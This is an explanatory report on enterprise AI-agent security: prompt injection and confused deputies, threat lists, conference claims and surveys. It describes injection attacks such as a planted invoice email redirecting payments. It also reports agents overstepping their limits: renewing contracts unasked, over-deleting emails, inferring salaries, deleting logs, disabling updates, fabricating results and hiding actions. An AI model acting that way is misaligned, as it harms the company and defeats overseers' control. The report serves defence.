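# Securing AI agents in enterprises, and attackers' use of the same agents

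## What an enterprise AI agent is and how it can be attacked or misused

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) works towards a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, search internal records and handle paperwork. This work requires access to the company's data and systems, so an agent can do damage if an outsider tricks it or if it takes harmful actions on its own. Criminals and state espionage units also use their own agents to break into companies.

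The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, as the industry association Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used a working definition when it asked the public about agent security in January 2026. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers systems that combine at least one generative model with software giving it tools for "a range of discretionary actions", provided those actions can make lasting changes outside the system. It does not cover a chatbot that only answers questions.

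### An agent that processes invoices

Suppose a manufacturer sets up an agent to handle its invoices. The agent reads suppliers' emails, checks each invoice against the company's records, and can request payments.

The model at its centre takes in text and produces text. It can't open a mailbox or move money. For that it depends on the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, context and tools and carries out its actions. When the next step requires an action, the model produces a tool call: a request that the harness run a function, such as reading a file or sending an email. One invoice might go like this:

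1. A supplier's email arrives. The harness gives the model the company's standing instructions, a list of tools and the text of the email.
2. The model produces a tool call to fetch the matching purchase order.
3. The harness fetches the order and adds its text to what the model already has.
4. The amounts match, so the model produces a second tool call, this time to request payment.
5. The harness passes the request to the payment system and adds the reply to the text. The model then finishes, or tries something else.

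Unlike ordinary software, an agent can respond to situations nobody wrote a rule for. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent filing travel expenses. When the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent, which hasn't been given the cap, asks the user whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for security chiefs, compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent handle the same invoice job. The employee notices odd details and asks a colleague. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an input falls outside them. The agent interprets the information it has, chooses among its tools and continues at software speed.

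In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 papers and graded agents on seven dimensions, including whose data they take in, who decides the order of steps, and whether they can change things or only look them up. More flexibility on any of these generally gives an attacker more opportunities. The invoice agent scores high on all three because anyone who has its address can email it, the model decides the order of steps, and the result can be a payment. Its tools, however, are limited to a short, known list.

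The agent's memory and credentials also matter for security. Memory is whatever the system keeps between steps or jobs, such as a note that a certain supplier always splits its bills in two. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let the agent into the mailbox, the ledger and the payment system.

Many products make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. Anthropic created it and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. Before MCP, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source needed its own custom connection. Now the maker of an accounting package can publish one MCP server, and any agent that supports the protocol can use it. The MCP website compares the protocol to a USB-C port. According to OpenAI's guide, one familiar service may expose many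 different actions. A connection that lets the invoice agent look up a supplier might also let it change that supplier's bank details.

### Why an agent can mistake data for instructions

The harness fetched the purchase order and passed it to the model as text, alongside the company's instructions and the supplier's email. Tool results typically reach the model as text. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, for example, describes a hosted service in which every tool takes a name and an input and returns a string of text. The model processes everything it receives as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next.

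In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a "parameterised query", which fixes in advance which part is a value, so that the database never runs that part as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such division between commands and values to enforce. Suppose a recruiter's system is instructed to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling it to approve that candidate for interview. The model processes both the recruiter's instruction and the text of the CV as tokens.

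Developers label where each piece of text came from and train models to rank the operator's instructions above anything in a document. But the labels are also tokens, and the ranking is a learned tendency that can fail. David C thinks it's quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. This argument is based on how models work, not on measurements, and it applies only to the model. A separate payment system, for example, can still refuse a payment if an email has misled the model.

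Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this weakness (a prompt is the text a model receives). In direct prompt injection, the attacker has access to the agent's input and enters malicious instructions there. A clerk who is allowed to chat with the invoice agent might order it to skip the purchase-order check. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or web page, and the agent follows them. This attacker needs no access to the manufacturer's systems and can send an invoice containing an instruction for the agent to redirect the payment to another account. NIST uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect injection that causes an agent to take harmful actions. Kim and colleagues consider this outside attacker the most constrained kind but a highly realistic one, which seems right for an agent whose job is to read strangers'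 emails.

A deceptive email can also mislead an agent without prompt injection. For example, a criminal who controls a supplier's mailbox might send an ordinary notice of new bank details. The notice contains false information but no instruction to the agent, so a filter that removed every planted instruction would not stop it. Such notices also fool human clerks. Kim and colleagues list this attack separately, as malicious data injection.

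Planted text can also affect an agent long after the email that carried it arrives. Anthropic's (2026) reply to NIST's request describes agents that save notes as they work and later treat those notes as settled. If the invoice agent records the false account number today and uses it next month, any check on incoming mail will have run weeks too early to catch that use. An agent can also cause this problem without an attacker, by saving a mistaken inference.

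### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of problem a "confused deputy" long before language models. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper in which the systems designer Norm Hardy told a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates code, at a commercial computing service. The compiler had permission to write in the directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user was relying on the compiler's permission, so the operating system allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

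Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, with no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The invoice agent fits this description closely because it can request a payment from the manufacturer, and a stranger who can't do that can still write to the agent.

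Hardy's solution was "capabilities", references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with one capability and the user's output with another, which the user had to supply. This works because a compiler's code has a separate place for each file. A model has no separate places for the company's instructions and the email's contents, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". The resulting advice is to assume some injections will succeed and to limit what they can do.

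The Australian Signals Directorate, with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives much the same advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance describes a hypothetical case similar to the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because they record a trusted agent's actions.

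This organisation neglected least privilege, the principle of giving a person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as needed. Under least privilege, the invoice agent could read only the invoice mailbox, request payments but not approve them, and look up bank details but not edit them. These limits reduce the blast radius, meaning the harm an agent could still do after all enforced controls have applied, but they do not make the model harder to fool.

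The agencies and OpenAI disagree about how far to take the principle. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which on a plain reading rules out the invoice agent. OpenAI, which sells agents, treats routine invoice payments as a reasonable use as long as any new commitment needs independent approval.

### Three different problems

An outsider turning a company's agent against the company is only one of the problems people discuss under AI agent security.

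An outsider can also use their own agent to attack the manufacturer, even if the manufacturer has no agents. The attacker's agent might research the accounts staff, draft phishing emails, try stolen passwords, and look for a route from the first compromised computer to the payment server. The attacker operates this agent, so it follows their instructions without having to be tricked. The manufacturer can't restrict the agent's permissions or read its logs, so it has to rely on the security of its own network and on what investigators have learned from earlier break-ins.

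An agent can also do harm with no attacker involved. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices keep moving. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but renewal means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. Anthropic's reply to NIST gives other examples. In one, a user asks an agent to delete emails from the past month and from a certain sender, meaning only emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. In another, an agent barred from the personnel system works out people's salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read.

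No permission check fails in any of these cases. Anthropic argues that they therefore fall outside the standard US definition of a security incident, which depends on whether someone acted "without lawful authority". The examples are constructed, so they can't show how often such cases occur. NIST evidently took the possibility seriously, since its request lists the behaviour of uncompromised models among the risks it asked about.

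Safe enablement means using agents under controls that limit the harm they can do. It covers both agents that attackers hijack and agents that go wrong on their own. It makes sense to handle the two together, because a control such as a payment limit works the same way whether an attacker manipulated the agent or the agent exceeded its instructions. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026) found wide agreement among respondents to NIST's request that agents bring new security threats and that worry about these threats is holding back adoption.

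Attackers' own agents fall under threat intelligence, the study of threat actors (people or groups that carry out attacks, such as a criminal gang or a state espionage unit) and their methods. NIST also treats this as a separate subject. It asked respondents to leave out the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, which it covers in other guidance. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction.

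Attackers can steal an agent's credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' secret keys are easy to steal when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. A thief with an invoice agent's key can request payments in the agent's name without having to deceive the model. If the agent had been using a clerk's login, the theft would be harder to investigate, because the logs would show the clerk's name whether the clerk, the agent or the thief had made the request. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for digital identity, told NIST that this kind of credential sharing is the most pressing threat to agent systems today, though an identity body may be inclined to rank it first.

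Attackers can also use their own agents to attack a company's agents. David C expects that an attacker will usually need several attempts to refine an injection, and that defenders will have a chance to detect the failed ones. An attacker's agent could do the refining by sending the manufacturer one variant after another. In March 2026 Anthropic told NIST that most attackers still found phishing and ransomware more profitable than attacking agents, and that it expected this to change. By August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools to use against agents. This suggests that criminals now think agents are worth the effort, though it doesn't show that they have stolen money with these tools.

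The evidence on these problems comes from security leaders' talks and survey responses, threat models and designs, experiments on hijacking agents and defending them, incidents in deployed systems, threat-intelligence reports on real intrusions, and controlled tests of what agents can do in attack and defence.

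## What security leaders say at conferences and in surveys

Much of the public evidence on agent security comes from people in the field describing their worries at conferences and in surveys. The main conferences in this evidence are Black Hat USA, held in Las Vegas each August, and RSAC, held in San Francisco each spring. RSAC drew over 43,500 people in March 2026, according to the research firm Forrester's *RSAC 2026* (2026), and more than 600 vendors there were selling protection for AI or products that use it. Black Hat USA drew more than 23,000 people in August 2026, with AI as the dominant theme, ReversingLabs (2026) reported. Black Hat also scheduled conferences for late 2026 in Toronto, Bengaluru, Riyadh and London (7 to 10 December).

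### Early warnings in 2025

SiliconANGLE's *Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (2025) reported that Jeff Moss, the founder of Black Hat, asked the audience at the August 2025 conference who understood what was going on, then answered for them, "Nobody." Apostol Vassilev, who supervises a research team at NIST, told the audience that a recent report on hacking agentic applications by Coalfire, a cybersecurity company, showed a 100% success rate. He advised companies to expose agents only to "assets and data you are willing to live without".

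The 100% figure measures what professionals achieved when they set out to break these applications, not how often criminals try or succeed. But Vassilev's advice doesn't depend on the exact rate, because the loss from any hijacking depends on what the agent can reach. A manufacturer can't live without its main bank account, so the advice seems to rule out giving an agent access to it. The agent could still pay invoices from a separate account that holds only a few days' routine payments.

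In a report published during the same conference, the security company CrowdStrike said that criminals and hostile states were using generative AI to deceive more people and work faster, and were increasingly targeting companies' own agents (summarised in Computer Weekly, 2025).

### Treating agents as identities

By RSAC in March 2026, discussion of safe enablement had turned to specific controls, and several speakers wanted companies to treat each agent as an identity. In corporate security, an identity is the account a system uses to recognise who is making a request, decide what they may do and log what they did. Companies already manage accounts for employees and "service accounts" for software that runs unattended, such as a nightly backup.

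Matt Caulfield, who runs identity products at Cisco, argued that agents fit neither model. *Agents Without Owners*, an account of the conference by the consultancy USDM, gives the reasoning. An agent has an employee's broad access but works at machine speed, without an employee's judgement. Managing agents as service accounts wouldn't help much, because hardly any company has its service accounts under control. Forrester's analysts likewise told their audience that agents are neither human nor ordinary nonhuman identities.

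Caulfield wanted companies to start by finding their agents and naming a human owner for each. A gateway between the agents and the company's systems would then check each request, and permissions would last only as long as the task. Caulfield's colleague Kevin Kennedy called this "action control". Existing controls mostly limit who can get into an application, while Kennedy also wanted to check what happens inside it. For instance, an agent might be allowed to delete a file, but a breaker would stop it if it deleted a thousand in a second.

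Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, explained the idea with a story about hiring. In the keynote text Cisco published, a company hires 1,000 experts overnight, can't check their references and has to give them access to all its systems on the first day. Another RSAC speaker extended the comparison to staff who leave, and warned that some organisations keep agents on their networks long after the agents stop being useful. USDM compared these agents to a former employee whose badge still opens the door.

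An identity check does little against hijacking, however, because a hijacked agent still logs in under its own genuine identity. Caulfield gave the example of an agent that reads the wrong thing in the morning and becomes an insider threat. After interviewing a Cisco executive, VentureBeat attributed the failure to authorisation, meaning the decision about what a known agent may do. Five vendors released identity frameworks for agents at RSAC, but VentureBeat judged that none, including Cisco's, closed every gap.

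The case for identity was still popular in August. According to WeLiveSecurity, David Weston, who leads agentic security at Microsoft, said at Black Hat that agents log in, use tools and inherit permissions much as employees do, but without the oversight that would make them accountable. ISG Research, an analyst firm, predicted that 70% of technology leaders will require a governed identity for every agent by 2029, but gave no supporting data.

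### Monitoring "intent"

When speakers say companies should monitor an agent's "intent", they roughly mean comparing what the agent does with the task it was given. An invoice agent that renews a subscription without being asked can pass every identity and permission check, so catching the mistake would require this comparison.

Two Forrester analysts, Jeff Pollard and Heidi Shey, argued at Black Hat 2026 that security teams need records that run from the original instruction to the outcome, and some way to recognise when an agent has departed from its authorised objective. Their reason was that an agent can change course partway through a job and cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. Forrester (2026) pointed to OpenAI's account, at the same conference, of how its own test agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without setting off an alert.

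Vendors use "intent" more loosely. At RSAC, Forrester's analysts heard it applied to users' prompts and to agents' actions, usually in connection with detecting when behaviour drifts or when someone redirects an agent. The analysts considered this only half of the definition because it leaves out what the user asked for. SiliconANGLE's *Finding big money for AI and a smaller world for security* (2026) described two such products at Black Hat. Certiv sells "behavioral and intent monitoring" to the people who own agents. Ent sells "intent-aware protection", which records mouse clicks, opened files and screenshots on employees' computers.

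These products record behaviour and infer intent from it. The inference may often be right, but neither Forrester nor SiliconANGLE gave an error rate for any product. Recording employees' screens also reduces their privacy. Forrester warned that, without more precise terms, securing intent will become ordinary monitoring under a new name.

Jameeka Green Aaron, chief information security officer of the meditation company Headspace, was sceptical of AI controls in general. "In every implementation of AI that I've built, the guardrails have failed," Aaron told an RSAC panel, as IT Brew (2026) reported. Aaron thought the guardrails were set up properly and blamed the technology's unpredictability. This is one person's experience, though from someone who runs these systems.

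### Forecasts about attackers

RSAC's speakers also expected attackers to use AI much more. The SANS Institute's *RSAC 2026* (2026) presented the training organisation's yearly list of the five most dangerous new attack techniques, and for the first time all five involved AI. At a panel run by the security vendor Illumio, Sherrod DeGrippo, Microsoft's general manager of global threat intelligence, predicted that a "unicorn threat actor" would arrive "very soon". DeGrippo meant an attacker with exceptional skill, reach, automation and persistence, who would act for social causes rather than money.

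The forecast is hard to test because it has no date and no measure of what counts as exceptional. Five months later, Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026) described many criminals and several groups linked to China, but no activists of this kind.

In a keynote at Black Hat 2026, Weston argued that AI is ending the scarcity of serious security flaws. Companies rely on barriers such as encryption and the software that separates one cloud customer from another. Flaws that could break these barriers used to be rare and expensive to find, so most intruders went around them with phishing emails or stolen passwords. According to IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026), Weston said the volume of vulnerabilities was nine times what it had been in March.

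That figure counts flaws, not the attackers who have used them. Defenders are also finding flaws in large numbers. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran its own AI system on 3,915 open-source projects for two months and confirmed 14,090 flaws, nearly all of them previously unreported. Forrester left open whether AI is bringing a lasting increase in flaws or clearing an existing backlog.

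OpenAI's Michael Dalton went further than Weston. He said of the Hugging Face break-in that "AI-orchestrated, fully automated offensive attacks are real now" (Fowler, 2026, *AI agents are teaming up. People should too*). One case shows that such attacks can happen, but this one involved a laboratory's experimental agents and no criminal. Levi Gundert of the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future said defenders have "six to 12 months" before attackers overwhelm them. His forecast has a deadline, between February and August 2027, but he didn't define "overwhelmed".

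Research released around the conference was less dramatic. Virtualization Review concluded that attackers were using AI to write software, scout targets and run larger operations, but still depended on phishing, stolen credentials and badly configured systems. Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, traced more than half of the break-ins it handled in the second quarter to phishing. In a campaign Unit 42 studied, a Chinese-speaking attacker automated the scouting but kept manual control of the exploitation, and didn't fully compromise the intended targets.

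Claims about attackers' speed need particular care. In an article about RSAC, ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, stated that an attack is over 22 seconds after the attacker gets in. The monitoring company Dataminr said intruders take under 30 minutes to spread beyond the first compromised system, a period known as "breakout time". Derek Manky of the security company Fortinet told theCUBE Research that the "attack window" had shrunk to under 20 hours. These figures must describe different intervals, because an intruder who needs several minutes to spread beyond the first system can't have finished the attack in 22 seconds.

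### Whether agents bring new risks

Some people in the field think agents mostly expose old mistakes. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. If a company has given a clerk too many permissions, an agent that works through the clerk's account gets them all and can use them much faster. Alissa Abdullah, Mastercard's deputy chief security officer, complained at Black Hat 2026 that many organisations are racing to adopt AI while they still have "baseline problems" to clean up. A year earlier, Vassilev remarked that agents touch the same infrastructure defenders have been trying to protect for decades.

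In SiliconANGLE's *Bringing the cyber community into the battle against agentic insecurity* (2026), the industry analyst Jason English thought one could replace agents with cloud computing in the talk at RSAC and the underlying story would stay the same. The security company BeyondTrust reported that 75% of the completed investigations in an index of its own research projects involved identity or privilege. This seems to support English's view, though the figure partly reflects what the company chose to study.

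Others say agents create new risks. RK (2026) points out in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read* that AI systems now read live data, call outside tools, write to databases and sometimes act with no human involved. Each of these abilities gives attackers an opening that chatbots didn't. Caulfield warned at RSAC of "a whole new level of security risk", in a talk that Cisco (2026) wrote up alongside the products it was launching. Another RSAC speaker warned that because an agent pursues a goal, it may look for another route when a firewall or a missing permission blocks the first.

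The two camps are partly comparing agents with different things. RK compares them with chatbots, which couldn't change anything, while Cosgrove is concerned with permissions that companies had already granted. RK agrees that the model is rarely the weak point, and blames the workflow around it.

If a company fixed all its permissions, a criminal could no longer use an invoice agent to read contracts or change personnel records, but could still try to redirect a payment, because the agent needs its payment tool to do its job. This problem isn't entirely new, since Hardy described confused deputies in 1988, but an ordinary business program can now become a confused deputy by reading an email.

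This suggests that the inherited-risk camp is right about where to begin, but that other measures are needed as well. Security chiefs seem to have begun there. Townsend (2026), in *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, found them rethinking basic security practice to keep agents with too many privileges from causing unintended harm.

### Whether safer code removes the bugs

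Two keynote speakers at Black Hat 2026 gave different impressions of how much protection companies can get from better programming. Weston thought defenders would lose if they tried to patch each flaw as fast as attackers found it, and wanted them to build software in which whole classes of flaw can't occur. One way is to use memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent most errors where a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Older languages such as C allow these errors, and attackers can exploit them to take control.

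Weston's evidence came from Google. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026), memory errors fell from about 75% of Google's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% by 2025, with none reported in 5 million lines of new, safer code. These percentages don't give the number of flaws avoided, because a share can also fall when other kinds of flaw increase. If the number of other flaws held steady, then for every 100 flaws in 2019 there would be about 31 in 2025, of which about six would be memory errors and 25 would be other mistakes that Rust does not necessarily prevent.

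The next morning Yan Shoshitaishvili, an academic who studies software vulnerabilities, gave a keynote, listed in thenote.app's *Black Hat preview* as "Vulnerability Research in the Agentic Age". Shoshitaishvili described attempts to rewrite important C and C++ libraries in Rust. According to Forrester, the bugs did not disappear.

Other evidence supports both speakers. In a keynote at the NDSS security symposium, Wallach (2026) said that Google's gradual rewriting of sensitive Android code in Rust had substantially reduced memory errors but not eliminated them. On a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), a researcher who had used AI agents to search real Rust projects reported 63 confirmed flaws, two of them in image-processing code from the Chromium browser project. Rust code therefore has flaws, but without the same programs in C for comparison, we can't tell whether Rust reduced them.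 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, expects Rust to prevent many common C mistakes but calls it "not a silver bullet" (Slashdot, *Rust Will Save Linux From AI, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman*).

The disagreement is narrower than it first looks, because Weston conceded that memory-safe languages can't eliminate every kind of flaw. For the most critical code, he also recommended formal verification, which uses mathematics to check whether a program's logic can fail. Cost is the harder problem, since Wallach cited an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines of code, or $1,000 a line. Weston hopes AI will make engineers productive enough to afford this, but 1Password's tests of AI-written patches, released at the same conference, are a reason to check AI-written code carefully.

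Neither speaker's remedy would stop prompt injection, which works just as well on an agent whose harness is written entirely in Rust.

### What the surveys measured

At RSAC, Caulfield presented survey results showing that 85% of organisations were adopting AI agents but only 5% had scaled them to production, and many others later repeated these figures. Caulfield said the survey covered 200 IT and security leaders, and Cisco says they came from its own customers. Cisco's infographic *Agentic AI is here. It's time for security to catch up* (2026) divides the results into five stages. Fifteen per cent had no plans and 5% were in production. Early experimentation, pilots and limited production tests each had between 22% and 30%.

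The 85% therefore includes everyone except those with no plans. A company where a few engineers had tried out an agent would count towards it. The wording also changed as people repeated the figure. Cisco's blog post says 85% are "experimenting with, piloting, or deploying" agents, while CX Today's *Cisco Warns on AI Agent Risks, Launches New Security Capabilities* says 85% "had experimented". Patel's keynote text says 85% of major enterprises had pilots underway. The keynote claim can't be right, because at least 22% of respondents had got no further than early experimentation. Cisco's regional figures for piloting or production range from 48% to 61%.

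The 5% excludes at least another 22% who were running limited tests in production, so at least 27% had an agent in production in some form. Since 5% of 200 people is ten people, Cisco's observation that the successful deployments are almost entirely internal, in areas such as IT operations and finance, describes about ten organisations.

Other surveys from 2026 produced very different numbers. Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026) previewed a survey of people who run computer networks. Strike48 (2026), which sells security agents, asked security leaders how far along they were with agents in their own security operations. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reported a survey by Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, that asked business leaders about the incidents they expected.

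| Survey | Respondents | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, security | 200 IT and security leaders, all from Cisco customers | Agentic AI anywhere in the organisation | 85% at any stage beyond "no plans"; 5% in production |
| Cisco, networks | 1,396 respondents in network operations | Agentic AI for running networks | 51% have deployed it in production |
| Strike48 | 100 security leaders at large and mid-sized companies | Agents in security operations | 36% in production for at least one use |
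| Arkose Labs, via Stojan | 300 enterprise leaders | Security or fraud incidents driven by AI agents | 97% expect a material one within 12 months |

Two Cisco surveys from the same year reported 5% and 51%, largely because they asked different questions. The 5% had agents in what Cisco calls "broad production" across an organisation, while the 51% had deployed them for one function. Respondents needed only a single use to be counted in Strike48's 36%. Respondents may also have differed in how much they knew about their companies' agents. In Caulfield's survey, 83% of security leaders agreed that business units were deploying agents faster than security teams could assess them, so some of those leaders probably didn't know about all the agents their own companies were running.

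The meaning of "agent" also varies. Neither Cisco's blog post nor its infographic defines the term, which leaves respondents to decide whether a chatbot with a search tool counts. Forrester noticed at RSAC that most sellers of security-operations software now call their products agentic, often just because the product contains an AI agent. Under a loose enough definition, almost everyone has adopted agents. In Cisco's *The Race to Agentic AI*, a survey of 650 executives with the research firm Omdia, 87% said agentic AI had already brought fundamental change.

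Figures about incidents are even weaker evidence. Arkose's 97% is the share of respondents who expect an incident, not the share who have had one. An incident "driven" by an AI agent might also be one where an outsider's agent attacks the company's website, which is a different problem from a hijacked company agent. Only 26% of the same respondents were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident, so even a survey about past incidents could get unreliable answers.

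IBM's *The identity problem at the heart of agentic AI security* includes an unrelated 97% figure. Of the organisations that reported an AI-related security incident, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI. The figure excludes organisations that had no incident. If 97% of those also lacked the controls, it would not be evidence that the controls prevent incidents.

Intelligibberish's *The Agentic AI Security Crisis* (2026) gives a third number, that 88% of organisations had a "confirmed or suspected" agent security incident in the past year. The article is about a Cisco report, but Cisco's accounts of its RSAC survey don't contain this figure. Even with a clear source, the wording would be a problem because a mistaken suspicion would count the same as a theft.

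Surveys are more useful when they cover respondents' own preparations. In ISACA's 2026 poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Such admissions are reliable, but people's claims to have things under control are less so. The security company ArmorCode found that 90% of organisations claimed visibility into their use of AI, while 59% admitted to AI running outside their governance processes.

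### Speakers and sponsors with products to sell

Cisco used its survey to explain why so few agents had reached production. Nearly 60% of security leaders saw security as the main barrier to wider adoption, and in the text of his keynote, Patel attributed the whole gap between 85% and 5% to a lack of trust. He also announced Cisco products meant to restore that trust. Patel may be right, but pilots of a new technology take time, and some fail because the technology isn't useful enough or costs too much. Three months later, Cisco's *The key to agentic AI adoption?* (2026) reported on another survey, of more than 3,400 IT decision-makers, and concluded that the key was the network, for which Cisco also sells products.

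Similar interests are common at the conferences. Black Hat (2026) announced over 100 peer-reviewed briefings and over 120 sponsored sessions for its 2026 event, with Cisco among the top sponsors. Gundert, who warned that defenders need their own AI agents within a year, works for a company that sells threat intelligence. Mastercard owns that company, and Fowler's article appeared on Mastercard's website. English, who covered both 2026 conferences for SiliconANGLE, disclosed that several companies in the articles were past or present clients and that the organisers had paid the cost of attending.

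The speakers may still be right. A company may sell identity products because it noticed early that identity was a problem. But the same talks and surveys could exist whether or not the products worked, so they aren't evidence that the products work. Prizes and investment don't show that the products work either. Geordie AI, a start-up that finds and monitors companies' agents, won RSAC's Innovation Sandbox contest in 2026, and ISACA's article treated the win as proof that the industry needs such products. Forrester, commenting on the large stands of newly funded start-ups at Black Hat, said that funding doesn't indicate a product's quality.

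Testimony deserves more weight when the speaker has little to gain from it. Vassilev works for a standards body and advised companies to limit what they give agents. OpenAI sells agents, yet Dalton told a security conference how OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company. Aaron admitted to failures in systems Aaron had built.

Conferences also show fairly well what the industry is paying attention to, although the exhibition halls exaggerate it. *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), by Straiker, a company that sells protection for agents, counted 35 of the conference's 121 briefings (29%) as relevant to AI security. DEF CON, a hacker convention, followed in the same city within days. In *Postcards From Las Vegas* (2026), an account of both events, the security researcher Plaskett found far less about AI and agents at DEF CON and thought this was to be expected at a conference without vendors.

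## Threat models for enterprise agents

A threat model is a structured description of how a particular system could be harmed. It covers the valuable assets the system can reach, who or what could damage them, how the damage could happen, and which controls are in place to prevent it. The manufacturer needs a threat model of its own invoice agent to decide which permissions the agent should lose. Knowing from conference talks that other companies worry about agents isn't enough to make that decision.

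OpenAI's guide for security chiefs recommends connecting the authorised task, the inputs that can influence the agent, and the agent's authority. It suggests starting with small pieces, such as one access key or one connected service, and asking what an attacker could do with each. This makes it easier to see how a problem such as prompt injection would affect the whole system.

A security team can build a threat model by working through a published list of risks, or by tracing how text that an outsider could have written might lead an agent to take a harmful action.

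### Lists of risks

The main list of threats to agents comes from OWASP, a community of security specialists known for its lists of common flaws in web applications. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced the ten entries. More than 100 people contributed, according to OWASP (2025), and the expert reviewers included NIST's Apostol Vassilev. The short descriptions here are based on slides Sotiropoulos presented in January 2026.

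1. Agent goal hijack: text planted in an email or document replaces the agent's task with the attacker's.
2. Tool misuse and exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool, within its permissions, to do something harmful, such as deleting valid records that an attacker has passed off as old.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: the agent acts with authority it shouldn't have, for example because another agent passed on a powerful access key during a handover.
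4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: the agent trusts an outside tool, model or other component that is malicious or compromised.
5. Unexpected code execution: something the agent has read leads it to write or run harmful code.
6. Memory and context poisoning: an attacker gets false information into the agent's notes or reference documents, where it distorts later jobs.
7. Insecure inter-agent communication: an attacker forges, alters or resends messages between agents that don't check who sent them.
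8. Cascading failures: one error or false signal sets off harmful actions by a chain of connected agents.
9. Human-agent trust exploitation: a person approves a harmful action because the agent's explanation sounds authoritative.
10. Rogue agents: an agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own, sometimes hiding what it has done.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance use five broader categories in their May 2026 guidance and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

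Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. For example, an attacker could use a procurement agent to approve payments. Design and configuration risks come from the way a company sets up an agent. For example, a customer-support agent might include a scheduling component from another company, in a system that checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can use the old approvals to reach account-management functions, and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

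Behaviour risks cover agents that act in unexpected ways, with or without an attacker. For example, an insider with no special privileges asks an update agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.

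Structural risks come from the connections among agents and tools. The agencies describe a group of agents that keep handing each other vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then make up results, others accept them as true, and one picks a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the group. Accountability risks arise when nobody can tell what caused an action. If separate agents plan, look up information and carry out the work, and together they approve a wrong payment, investigators may not be able to tell from the logs which agent made the mistake.

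The two lists overlap a good deal, although any matching is approximate.

| Five Eyes category | Closest OWASP entries |
|---|---|
| Privilege | Identity and privilege abuse; tool misuse |
| Design and configuration | Supply chain vulnerabilities; identity and privilege abuse |
| Behaviour | Goal hijack; tool misuse; rogue agents |
| Structure | Supply chain vulnerabilities; insecure inter-agent communication; cascading failures |
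| Accountability | None |

OWASP has no entry for actions that nobody can explain afterwards, though Sotiropoulos's slides recommend logging everything. Code execution, memory poisoning and misplaced human trust don't clearly fit any of the agencies' five categories, but the agencies mention malicious scripts and memory when they discuss an agent's components. OWASP's "rogue agent" entry includes agents that go wrong without an attacker, while the agencies use the term for a compromised agent that spreads false information to others.

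Lists like these help a team notice risks it has missed. For example, a company that has thought only about malicious emails may not have considered false messages from other agents. But a single attack can fit several entries. If an email gets the invoice agent to save a false account number and pay it next month, the attack involves goal hijack, memory poisoning and tool misuse, and the team still has to decide where to intervene.

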